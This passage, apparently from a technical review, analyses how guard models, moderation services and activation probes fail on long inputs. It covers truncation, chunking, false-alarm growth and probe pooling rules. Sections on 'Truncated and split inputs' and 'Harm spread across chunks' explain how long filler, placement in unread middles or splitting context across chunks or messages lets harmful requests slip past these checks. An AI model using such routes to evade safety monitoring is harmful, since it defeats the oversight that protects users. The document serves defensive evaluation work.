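The context window probably explains much of this conflict. Veseli and colleagues filled the window but never exceeded it, whereas Chen and colleagues' longest inputs exceed the windows of some guards. Six of their 15 configurations use Qwen models, which have a standard window of about 32,000 tokens. Between 16,384 and 32,768 words, unsafe recall over all positions fell by an average of 17.6 points in these six and by 1.9 points in the other nine. (WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which also have windows too small for the longest inputs, had almost no recall left to lose.)

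If an input is longer than the standard window, its last part lies at positions that were rare or absent in the model's training, or the software may drop that part. Either would lower recall most for passages at the end. This explanation is an inference from each guard's overall recall, because the paper doesn't give each guard's recall by position at 32,768 words. Chen and colleagues left that length out of their three groups because several guards often gave neither label at that length.

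### Harmful sentences in a numbered list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that harmful sentences were hardest to detect at the end, even in short inputs. They used numbered lists of 1,500 tokens in which a quarter of the text was harmful, and put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list or spread them throughout. Llama 3 had the highest recall and macro-F1 when the harmful sentences were in the first third, and the lowest when they were in the last. When they were spread throughout, performance was usually close to the average of the three positions.

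Qwen 2.5 gave the same order. Mistral was also weakest at the end, but on the offensive-language and toxic-comment datasets it did slightly better with the middle than with the beginning. This is unlikely to come from sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited number of preceding tokens, although Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that it may. The first version of Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, which is longer than the whole list, and the version they tested doesn't use one.

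Both research teams found that the beginning is a good position, but they disagree about the end. For harmful prompts, Chen and colleagues found the end about as good as the beginning up to 16,384 words. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Chen and colleagues | Ghorbanpour and Fraser |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | One passage | About a dozen sentences in one third of the list |
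| Length | 256 to 32,768 words | 1,500 tokens |
| Models | Guard models | General-purpose models |
| Instructions | Depend on the guard, often on both sides of the text | Before the text |
| Answer | One label | Sentence numbers in ascending order |

Length doesn't explain the weak end well. A list of 1,500 tokens is about as long as Chen and colleagues' 1,024-word inputs, and in their prompts the ends did better than the middle at every length. The list also fills only about 18% of Llama 3's context window and 5% of the other two models' windows, and at such low percentages the results of Veseli and colleagues would lead us to expect a weak middle.

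The choice of base model doesn't explain much either, because PolyGuard is built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested. PolyGuard was robust to position in much longer inputs, while the base model did best when harmful sentences came at the beginning of a short list. Either the safety training reduced the model's bias toward the beginning, or the list task created that bias. It's unclear which, because neither study tested the same model on both tasks.

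The placement of the instructions could also matter, since a model that reads left to right can interpret each sentence in light of the instructions only if they come first. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the question both before and after the text instead of only after it. The change raised the worst accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6% to 100% on looking up identifiers, but made little difference on answering questions from passages. The last sentences in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists are also the furthest from the instructions, which might make them harder to judge, but the study didn't vary where the instructions went.

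The form of the answer is probably the most important difference, although this too is an inference. A guard gives one label for the whole input, while the list task requires sentence numbers in ascending order. Since Llama 3 tends to list about the right number of sentences, it may start at the top and stop when it has listed enough. It would then do well when the harmful sentences come first and badly when they come last.

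A simple calculation shows how much this habit could affect the scores. Sentences average about 30 tokens, so a list has about 50 sentences, of which about 12 are harmful. When all 12 are in the first third, they make up about three quarters of the 16 or so sentences there. A model that always answered with the numbers 1 to 12 would then get about nine right, giving it a recall and precision of about 75%. If the harmful sentences were in the last third, the same answer would score zero. Llama 3 does more than repeat a fixed answer, but even a slight tendency to list low numbers would make it seem better at finding harmful sentences at the beginning.

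### How left-to-right reading favours the ends

The structure of language models gives some positions more influence than others. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that left-to-right reading gives the beginning of the input more and more influence as information passes through the layers.

If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and the tokens before them, the last token gets a third of its information from each in the first layer. By then, half of the second token's information also comes from the first, so in the next layer the last token receives information from the first token both directly and through the others. After two layers, 61% of its information comes from the first token and only 11% from itself. Wu and colleagues proved that with attention alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as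 the number of layers grows.

Real models also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps more of its own information. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives formulas that include both effects. The table applies them to the example. In the last row, the residual connection and attention contribute equally.

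| Network | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 layers, attention only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 2 layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row has the U shape even though the model hasn't learned anything. Chowdhury found the same shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights by measuring how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final output. A trained version kept the overall shape but had extra spikes at the boundaries between documents.

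Equal weights don't work for deep networks, because the first token again dominates after enough layers. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much attention contributes at each layer of ten trained models, and used those contributions as weights to predict each token's influence. The average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.60 for equal weights and 0.62 for attention alone.

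But a token can strongly influence the output without helping the model answer correctly. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the measure shows how well a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and failures in the middle to future work.

The theory also needs some care when applied to guards, because a guard's template usually occupies the first and last tokens of the input, so the harmful passage is usually not quite at either end. In the untrained model, the residual connections give an advantage only to the very last token, which belongs to the template. Chowdhury reports that training spreads this advantage backwards over nearby tokens, which might let a passage just before the template benefit.

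The same problem arises with attention sinks, the first few tokens of an input, which attract a lot of attention in many heads even when they carry little meaning. In a guard, these tokens usually belong to the template too, so a harmful passage at the start of the user's text doesn't get that attention. Sinks may still matter indirectly. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, disrupted the sinks in models trained to recall lists. The preference for the beginning disappeared and recall of the whole list got worse, but recall of the most recent items didn't change.

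### Distance and training data

Position encodings, which give a model each token's position, can make it attend more to tokens near the end of the input. One method, ALiBi, lowers the match score between two tokens by a fixed amount m for each token of distance. With m = 0.01, a distance of 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 10 and divides the attention weight by about 22,000. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position. Wu and colleagues show that rotary encodings can also make attention fall with distance, but usually much more gradually.

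This bias towards nearby text competes with the advantage of early tokens. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of ALiBi without residual connections, a token's total influence over t layers peaks at a distance of about t/(eᵐ − 1) from the last token. For 32 layers and m = 0.1, that is about 300 tokens. Adding layers moves the peak towards the beginning of the input, and increasing m moves it towards the end.

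Chowdhury found that removing the rotary encodings hardly changed the pattern of influence in the untrained model, and concluded that they aren't needed for the U shape. The encodings could still play a role after training, because a model with random weights hasn't yet learned to use the position information. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove that encodings which favour nearby tokens shift influence towards the end.

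Training data can determine whether these tendencies affect accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the label of an item among eight labelled examples. When the right example was equally likely to be in any position, the networks were biased towards the beginning, and deeper networks were more biased. When the right example was always either first or last in training, networks with position encodings did worse when it was in the middle. No other pattern of training data they tried caused this weakness in the middle.

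Salvatore and colleagues got similar results by training GPT-2 models and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list, in any order, tended to start with the first item and move forward, which resembles the tendency that might explain Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results. Models trained to repeat only the last few items favoured the end of the list. When trained on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the middle items less well, while the Llama model still recalled almost everything but tended to start from either end.

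The direction of reading also mattered. A T5 model, whose encoder lets each token use the text on both sides, learned to repeat whole lists without favouring the beginning. Liu and colleagues had also found that the accuracy of Flan-UL2, which has the same kind of encoder, varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions when the input was no longer than its training texts. On longer inputs, it did worse when the relevant text was in the middle. BERT-type safety classifiers also read in both directions, so they may be less sensitive to position within their short windows, although neither study tested one.

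Safety training can give a guard further position preferences. If most harmful requests in the training data come at the start or end of a user's message, the guard may not learn to check the middle. Some training against hidden instructions even teaches models to distrust text near the end. Training on harmful passages at every position might help. In Salvatore and colleagues' whole-list task, where every position mattered equally, the models recalled nearly all the items even though they still tended to start at the beginning. A guard might similarly become accurate at every position while keeping an underlying preference for some.

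## Truncated and split inputs

Position matters most when an input exceeds the classifier's length limit, because the classifier can't detect a harmful passage in text it never receives, however obvious the passage is. A classifier that receives the whole document but attends weakly to the middle may still detect a harmful passage there.

The 512-token limit of Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes from BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. To classify longer documents with BERT, people had to drop part of the text or split it. Part of a news article is often enough to identify its topic, because most of the paragraphs are about that topic. But a harmful request may take up a single sentence, and the rest of the document may give no hint of it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Overflow* that safety classifiers use the standard method for long documents, which is to split the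 text, score each piece and combine the scores.

### Which tokens go unread

Suppose an input has 2,000 tokens and the classifier can read 512. The operator has five simple options.

| Rule | Tokens read | Tokens unread |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | 1–512 | 513–2,000 |
| Keep the end | 1,489–2,000 | 1–1,488 |
| Keep both ends | 1–256 and 1,745–2,000 | 257–1,744 |
| Reject the input | None | 1–2,000 |
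| Split it into four chunks | 1–2,000 | None |

The first three rules truncate the input, and each leaves 74% of it unread. A 100-token harmful passage could start at any of 1,901 positions in this input. Under all three rules, the classifier receives none of the passage at 1,389 of these positions, or 73%. It receives the whole passage at 22% of positions if the operator keeps one end of the input, and at 17% if the operator keeps both, because two cuts can split the passage at more positions than one.

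Keeping both ends of a long input makes sense for some applications, since a user who pastes in a document will probably write the request before or after it. But the classifier then can't detect harmful content in the middle. In a test, this could look like weak attention to the middle, though truncation makes recall drop at an exact token position, while weak attention usually makes it decline more gradually.

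Rejecting the input is safe only if the application treats a missing verdict as a reason to block. If it treats the missing verdict as "safe", a user can avoid the check by writing a long message. But if it blocks, it refuses every long document, and most of them are harmless.

Truncation can also break a guard model's template. If the software adds the template first and then keeps only the start of the text, it may cut off the request for a verdict at the end. The model may then continue the conversation instead of answering "safe" or "unsafe". Shortening the conversation before adding the template avoids this.

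### Documented limits

Providers state their limits in different units, so the table converts tokens to characters at four characters per token, the ratio Google Cloud gives for its own service. The Azure limit comes from Microsoft's *Text Operations* reference, and the last row comes from Mistral (2026).

| Classifier | Documented limit | Approximate characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | 2,000 |
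| Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 characters per request | 10,000 |
| Google Model Armor, safety and injection filters | 65,536 tokens | 262,000 |
| Mistral Moderation 2 | 128,000-token window | 512,000 |

A forty-page document of about 120,000 characters would need 59 Prompt Guard chunks or 12 Azure requests, but would fit in a single request to either of the other two. However, WildGuard's recall was low even on inputs well within its window, so a large window doesn't guarantee detection.

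For Prompt Guard, Meta suggests scanning the chunks of a split input in parallel. OpenAI's moderation guide gives a size limit for images but not for text, and it doesn't give advice on splitting inputs. OpenAI also warns that a result can contain an error instead of scores, and that applications should check for an error before reading the scores.

Google Cloud's documentation is the most explicit about inputs over the limit. A Model Armor filter reports any match it finds, whatever the input's length. If it finds none and the input is over the limit, it returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND", so an application can't treat a skipped result as safe. The filter evidently reads some of an over-long input, since it can find a match there, but the documentation doesn't specify which part.

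This improves on an older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, which gave limits of 2,000 tokens for injection detection and 10,000 for harmful content. Above these limits, accuracy fell but the service returned no error, so an operator couldn't tell a full check from a partial one.

Model Armor still has some position limits. It checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text for malicious links, and it skips files larger than 4 MB. Operators can write rules that tell the service to ignore certain matches, but it applies these exclusion rules only to the first 0.5 MB of text. In a longer input, the service reports a match as "skipped" if no rule covers it in that first part. An application that lets skipped inputs through could pass text that a filter had matched.

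The number of characters that fit within the 0.5 MB limit also depends on the language. About 500,000 characters of English text fit, but only about 170,000 of Chinese, because most Chinese characters take up three bytes each.

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can report how many characters of a text it covered and how many the text contains, according to AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* page. An operator who logs both numbers can see when some of the text went unchecked.

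Splitting may also happen in software between the application and the classifier. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* page describes a gateway that splits long prompts at Azure's 10,000-character limit before checking them for attacks. A client library by RageAgainstThePixel splits long inputs to OpenAI's moderation service into chunks with adjustable size and overlap, and stops at the first chunk that the service flags. Operators need to know the software's settings to tell which text the classifier evaluated together.

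### Chunk size and overlap

Splitting the input lets the classifier process every token and makes the harmful passage a larger share of the text it classifies at once, which counteracts dilution. A 100-token passage makes up 5% of the 2,000-token input but about 20% of a 512-token chunk.

The passage can still fall across a chunk boundary. With four chunks and no overlap, this happens for 297 of the 1,901 possible starting positions, or 16%. If the boundary cuts the passage in half, each chunk has only 50 harmful tokens, and the harm may be unclear from either half alone. The passage's position in the document therefore still matters, but only through its distance from the nearest boundary.

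Overlapping chunks solve this for short passages. If each chunk repeats the last O tokens of the previous one, every passage of up to O + 1 tokens is complete in at least one chunk. A 100-token passage needs an overlap of at least 99 tokens. For chunks of W tokens and an input of L tokens, the number of chunks is (L − O)/(W − O), rounded up. With an overlap of 128 tokens, the 2,000-token input needs five chunks instead of four, and the classifier reads 2,512 tokens in total. With an overlap of 256 tokens, the input needs seven chunks.

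Smaller chunks raise the share further, but they split more passages and give the operator more verdicts to combine. The usual rule is to label the whole input unsafe if any chunk is unsafe. This is a form of maximum pooling, because it is the same as comparing the highest chunk score with the threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar reliance on a few high token scores causes detectors to raise false alarms when sensitive terms appear in harmless text.

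### How false alarms add up

Let f be the probability that the classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk. It passes a chunk with probability 1 − f. If errors in different chunks are independent, it passes all N chunks of a harmless document with probability (1 − f)ᴺ. The false alarm rate for the document is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

| False alarm rate per chunk | 4 chunks | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
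| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 12% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% | 99.9% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of chunks looks accurate on short texts, but it would flag 72% of harmless documents with 128 chunks. For the forty-page document, it would raise a false alarm 45% of the time if the document were split into 59 chunks and 11% of the time if it were split into 12. To wrongly flag only 1% of 128-chunk documents, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one chunk in 12,700. Measuring a rate that low takes a test set with far more harmless chunks than most safety benchmarks have. The operator can lower the per-chunk rate by raising the threshold, but the classifier then misses more harmful chunks.

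Errors in real documents are probably not independent. A toxicology textbook may trigger false alarms in dozens of chunks while a cookbook triggers none. When errors cluster like this, fewer documents contain at least one error. If every chunk of a document gets the same verdict, the rate for documents is the same as for chunks. With f at 1% and 128 chunks, the rate for documents could therefore be anywhere between 1% and 72%, depending on how strongly the errors cluster.

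False alarms also make unsafe recall look better than it is. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the chunks that contain a harmful passage and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a document with one harmful chunk out of 128, it has 127 more chances to flag something. If the errors are independent, unsafe recall for the whole document is 1 − 0.2 × 0.99¹²⁷, or 94%. The extra 14 points come from documents where the classifier missed the harmful chunk and flagged only harmless ones.

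### Chunked detection in long inputs

Chen and colleagues tested splitting on the same six guards they used for attention-head sharpening. They cut each input into non-overlapping chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and labelled the whole input unsafe if the guard flagged any chunk. Unlike sharpening, splitting doesn't require access to the guard's internals.

The best chunk size depended on input length. Averaged over the six guards, F1 was highest with 64-word chunks on 512-word inputs, 128-word chunks on inputs of 1,024 to 16,384 words, and 256-word chunks on 32,768-word inputs. On 256-word inputs, the guards did slightly better without splitting. The researchers therefore built a routing table that gives a chunk size, or no splitting, for each combination of guard, input length, and text type (prompt or response). They chose the settings using 70% of the harmful and harmless passages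 and tested them on the other 30%.

If the guard labels the whole input "unsafe", the procedure keeps that verdict, as with sharpening. Otherwise, it looks up the setting for the input's length and type and runs the guard again on the chunks.

The researchers used the same settings for four other test sets. Two contain only harmful prompts, one with long runs of harmful examples and one with harmful requests inside harmless text. The other two contain existing test responses that the researchers lengthened with Wikipedia text.

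| Test set | Measure | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia inputs | F1 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Long runs of harmful examples | Unsafe recall | 74% | 100% |
| Harmful requests in harmless text | Unsafe recall | 65% | 81% |
| Long responses, Qwen3Guard test | F1 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Long responses, ReasoningShield test | F1 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The average gain was 21.8 points, compared with 12.6 for sharpening. Most of the gain came from the weaker guards. The two NemotronGuards each gained 40 points and Llama Guard 3 gained 26. Shorter inputs made little difference to the guards that already handle long ones well. Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 points and PolyGuard lost 0.1.

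Most of YuFeng-XGuard's 22.7-point gain came from correcting its output format. On the prompts with long runs of harmful examples, 88% of its original outputs contained neither label, and splitting the inputs raised its recall from 11% to 100%. Its average gain on the other four test sets was only 6 points.

Routing added much less than splitting did. A single fixed setting for each guard raised the average over the five test sets from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full procedure, with routing, reached 83.6. An operator who can't tune settings for every input length could still get most of the benefit.

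Splitting also raised the guards' false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs they flagged, from 16.9% to 29.4% on the held-out Wikipedia inputs and from 26.3% to 31.5% on the first set of long responses. On the second set of long responses, the rate fell slightly, from 24.9% to 23.7%. The two prompt sets have no false alarm rate because they contain no harmless inputs, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on both.

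The averages also don't show how quickly the false alarm rate grows with the number of chunks. These results are for 32,768-word inputs with a fixed chunk size and no routing.

| Chunk size | Number of chunks | False alarm rate | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 512 | 75% | 0.76 |
| 128 words | 256 | 58% | 0.77 |
| 256 words | 128 | 45% | 0.78 |
| 512 words | 64 | 35% | 0.78 |

F1 barely changes with chunk size because the smallest chunks catch more harmful inputs than the largest but also produce more than twice as many false alarms. The averages imply that unsafe recall is roughly 95% with 64-word chunks and 79% with 512-word chunks. These effects roughly cancel out in F1 because 58% of the test inputs are harmful. A guard that labelled every input unsafe would have an F1 of 0.73 on this test set.

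Harmful inputs are much rarer in most real traffic. If 100 of 10,000 long documents are harmful, a guard with these error rates would catch about 95 of them with 64-word chunks and wrongly flag about 7,500 harmless documents. With 512-word chunks, it would catch about 79 and wrongly flag about 3,500. Neither would be acceptable for automatic blocking, but either might help choose which documents get a slower, more accurate check.

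The full procedure processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single pass on the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many on the longest. The initial pass accounts for 1 of that 2.9, and the text in the chunks accounts for roughly another 1. Most of the rest is probably the guard's template, which the software has to repeat for every chunk. Because the chunks can run in parallel, the delay may grow less than the token count.

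### False alarms on natural text

False alarms may be more common on ordinary documents than in these tests, because Chen and colleagues had already discarded any filler that a guard flagged. They filtered it in pieces about the size of a 256-word chunk, so they removed the kind of text most likely to cause a false alarm after splitting.

With 256-word chunks, the false alarm rate was 14.2% on inputs that fit in one chunk and 45.4% on inputs with 128. The passage labelled harmless, which may concern a sensitive subject, probably causes most of the 14.2%. If it causes as many false alarms in longer inputs, and errors are independent across chunks, a rough calculation shows that a rate of only 0.4% on each of the other 127 chunks is enough to reach 45.4%. If unfiltered text had a rate of 1% per chunk, the total would be 76%.

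Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller test with other kinds of filler. They took 800 passages, half of them harmful, and surrounded them with real conversations from WildChat, program code or Chinese Wikipedia text. They don't state whether they filtered the added text.

| Filler | F1 without splitting | F1 with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Program code | 0.68 | 0.80 |
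| Chinese Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Splitting helped with all three, so its benefit isn't specific to English encyclopedia articles. But the paper gives no false alarm rates for this test, and they can't be worked out from F1 alone. When half the inputs are harmful, a guard that labels everything unsafe has an F1 of 0.67, only slightly below the 0.71 for conversations. A guard with 60% recall and a 9% false alarm rate would score 0.71, but so would one with 80% recall and a 45% false alarm rate. An operator would probably accept only the first.

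Real conversations are also hard to use as harmless filler without checking them, because some contain harmful requests. A guard could correctly flag the filler in an input that the researchers had labelled harmless. To estimate the false positive rate on natural text fairly, people would need to check the flagged chunks instead of removing them beforehand or counting them all as errors.

### Harm spread across chunks

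Splitting an input works only if at least one chunk looks harmful by itself. Suppose a user pastes in a long personal account. Near the start, they mention that a former partner has moved away and obtained a court order against them. Several pages later, they ask how to find someone's current address from a photograph. By itself, the first part is an account of a breakup, and the second could come from someone trying to find an old friend. The request is alarming only to a reader who also knows about the court order.

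A classifier that reads the parts in separate chunks can't connect them. Overlap between chunks doesn't help, because it only joins text near a boundary. The assistant behind the classifier may read the whole input at once and combine parts that the classifier never sees together. Zhou and colleagues identify this mismatch as a general weakness of guards with short windows.

The same problem can arise when content is split across messages. Google Cloud's current *Model Armor overview* lists as a limitation that the service evaluates each prompt and response separately, without the conversation history. If the user in the example mentioned the court order in one message and asked about the photograph in the next, the service would evaluate the question without the information that makes it alarming, even though both messages would be far below its token limit.

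Splitting can also remove context that makes a text harmless. A threat in a novel, a slur in a court judgment or propaganda in a history lesson may look unsafe in a chunk that doesn't include the surrounding text. For a long response, the operator also has to decide whether to repeat the user's prompt with every chunk. Without the prompt, it may be unclear what the response is answering, but repeating a long prompt makes any harmful content a smaller share of each input again.

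Chen and colleagues' procedure reduces the risk of missing scattered harm, because the guard reads the whole input before it reads the chunks. The first pass may catch harm spread across distant parts if the connection between them is clear enough. The second pass may catch passages that were too diluted for the first. An encoder with a 512-token limit can't use this procedure on longer inputs, because it can't read them whole.

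*RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) combines the segment scores of a long response using the relations between segments. A parser based on rhetorical structure theory first maps how the segments relate to each other. For example, one segment may give evidence for another or contrast with it. An existing guard model scores each segment, and the method combines the scores step by step along the structure the parser found. It requires no new training data and no changes to the guard.

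This structure could help with both types of error. If a response quotes a threat and then condemns it, the link between the two segments could lower the weight of the quotation, whereas the usual rule would flag the response if the quotation alone scored high enough. Zhang and Wan report better detection on long text and significantly fewer false alarms across several benchmarks and guard models. That would make the method more attractive than Chen and colleagues' rule for applications with mostly harmless traffic, although no direct comparison on the same inputs has settled this. The method also depends on the scores for individual segments. If two segments are harmful only in combination and the guard gives both a low score, the link between them may not be enough to detect the harm.

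## Probes that combine token scores across a long input

A probe that scores every token has to combine far more scores than a guard that reads chunks. For a million-token input, it turns a million scores into one verdict, and the pooling rule it uses to do this largely determines how much filler it takes to hide a harmful passage.

### From token scores to a verdict

The probe multiplies the numbers in each token's activation vector by learned weights and adds up the results to get one score per token. Some probes first run each vector through a small neural network. The probe then combines the token scores into one score for the input, a step called pooling, and compares that score with its threshold.

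The table gives five common rules. L is the number of tokens and sⱼ is the score of token j.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | Σ sⱼ / L |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σ e^(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σ e^(aⱼ) |
| Exponential moving average | Highest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁ |
| Maximum | Highest sⱼ |
| Rolling window | Highest mean of any w consecutive scores |

The mean gives every token the same weight. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring each token before averaging also produces a heatmap of the tokens that raised the score. The attention-weighted mean sets each token's weight with a second learned score, aⱼ. An exponential moving average gives each new token weight α and multiplies the weights of all earlier tokens by 1 − α. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) proposed this rule for probes in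 *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, with α = 0.5, so a token's weight halves with each token that follows it.

Suppose an input of L tokens contains 50 consecutive harmful tokens that score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and a probe flags the input if the combined score is above 0. The mean score is (50 × 4 − (L − 50))/L, or 250/L − 1. This is +1.5 at 100 tokens, 0 at 250 and −0.975 at 10,000, so a probe that uses the mean misses the passage in any input of 250 tokens or more. A probe that uses the maximum detects it at every length, because the maximum is always +4.

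The next table applies all five rules. For the attention-weighted mean, aⱼ is 3 higher for the harmful tokens than for the others. The rolling window covers 10 tokens. The last column shows an input with no harmful passage, in which one token happens to score +4.

| Pooling rule | 100 tokens | 250 | 10,000 | 10,000, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.5 | 0 | −0.975 | −0.9995 |
| Attention-weighted mean | +3.8 | +3.2 | −0.5 | −0.99 |
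| Exponential moving average | +4 | +4 | +4 | +1.5 |
| Maximum | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Rolling window | +4 | +4 | +4 | −0.5 |

Attention weighting delays the loss of the passage but doesn't prevent it, because its weights come from the same softmax that dilutes attention inside guard models. In the example, the score falls below 0 at about 4,070 tokens. The last three rules detect the passage at any length, but the maximum and the moving average also raise a false alarm over the stray token. The rolling window doesn't, because the nine neighbouring scores outweigh that token's score. However, the window in this example would miss a harmful passage of one or two tokens, because they wouldn't raise its mean above 0.

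### Gemini probes on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the cyberattack task described earlier. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long. For the long tests, they added code from several software repositories to requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit, and they built the harmful ones in a similar way. The harmful request came at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository.

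The table shows error rates for seven of the probes and for three Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. The probe that the researchers call "MultiMax" has several heads and adds together the highest token score from each.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
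| Attention-weighted, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Rolling window with attention weights | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention weights | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

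The results closely match the arithmetic. The mean and attention-weighted probes worked on short attacks but missed most of the long ones. Most of the percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts. If the set was that size, the mean probe caught two of them and the attention-weighted probe caught 28.

The long attacks used different requests from the short ones, so harder requests could explain part of the increase. They can't explain much of it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones.

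Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for their further experiments. It takes an attention-weighted mean within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed about 7 of the 231 long attacks, even though it was trained only on short inputs. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search arrived at max pooling without being instructed to use it. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks, with 1.7% false alarms, although the search had used some long inputs to score the designs.

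Training on long inputs worked as well as changing the pooling rule. It cut the attention-weighted probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1%, so attention weighting can still work well at this length. In the example, 50 harmful tokens among 900,000 need an aⱼ about 8.4 higher than the filler's to raise the score to 0. Training on short inputs does little to produce so large a difference. But training on long inputs cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations of million-token inputs don't fit in the training chips' memory.

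The prompted language models differ from one another almost as much as the probes do. Flash-Lite, the smallest, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while Flash did no worse on long inputs than on short ones. So even a full language model can miss more attacks when the input contains a lot of filler.

The choice of filler might affect these rates. The researchers had Gemini name repositories related to each request, so the code around a cyberattack request may have concerned security. A probe that keeps the highest score could then flag a line of that code and appear to have found the request. The code around the harmless requests related to ordinary programming, so the measured false alarm rates may be lower than those that people who work on security software would see.

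### Why the maximum raises false alarms

A maximum-based probe is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer input, as is a guard that checks more chunks. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of +3, the probe would wrongly flag 0.3% of 100-token inputs, 27% of 10,000-token inputs and practically every million-token input. Real token scores aren't independent, so the rate would probably rise more slowly. Averaging over a window helps because the mean of 10 independent scores has about a third of the standard deviation of a single score.

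More heads can make the problem worse because each adds another maximum to the total. The 20-head MultiMax probe in the table wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless inputs, while a 10-head version flagged 8% and missed only one long attack. Each result comes from a single trained probe, and the researchers found that probes pooled this way varied a lot between training runs.

Part of the false alarm rate comes from the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on short inputs, minimising a weighted error in which each false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss rate. In an appendix, they made it count 50 times as much. The MultiMax probe with 44% false alarms then had only 4%, and it still missed just 2% of long attacks. But it missed 24% of short attacks, up from 8%. This pattern suggests that no single threshold suits both lengths, because the highest score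 tends to rise with length whether or not the input is harmful. (The new weights may also have led the researchers to select a different training run.)

He and colleagues address the same weakness by requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict, so one alarming keyword isn't enough. They report that this improved detection by 35.55% over strong earlier probes at a 1% false alarm rate. The requirement could cause a probe to miss very short harmful passages, which may not fill several windows.

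Another remedy is to train the probe mainly on the tokens it scores highest. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on recorded sessions of AI agents, up to 221,000 tokens long. They labelled segments of each session separately and gave most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each segment. In harmless segments, this lowers the scores most likely to cause false alarms. The finished probe pools by maximum, so it flags a session if any token's score crosses the threshold. It still flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens.

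This probe is a small recurrent network that keeps a summary of the text so far and updates it at each token, much like an exponential moving average whose α is recomputed each time. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 88.4% for a probe with attention weights over all the preceding text and 83.3% for one that scored each token by itself. The attention-weighted probe also flagged 16.7% of harmless segments, compared with 10.8% for the recurrent one. The attention-weighted probe's score may have stayed high after the harmful part ended, because an average over all the preceding text changes slowly.

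According to Alfano and colleagues, the other large developers also limit how far back a probe's average reaches. Anthropic's probe uses a rolling mean or an exponential moving average, and OpenAI's uses attention weights with a decay.

### Where the request was

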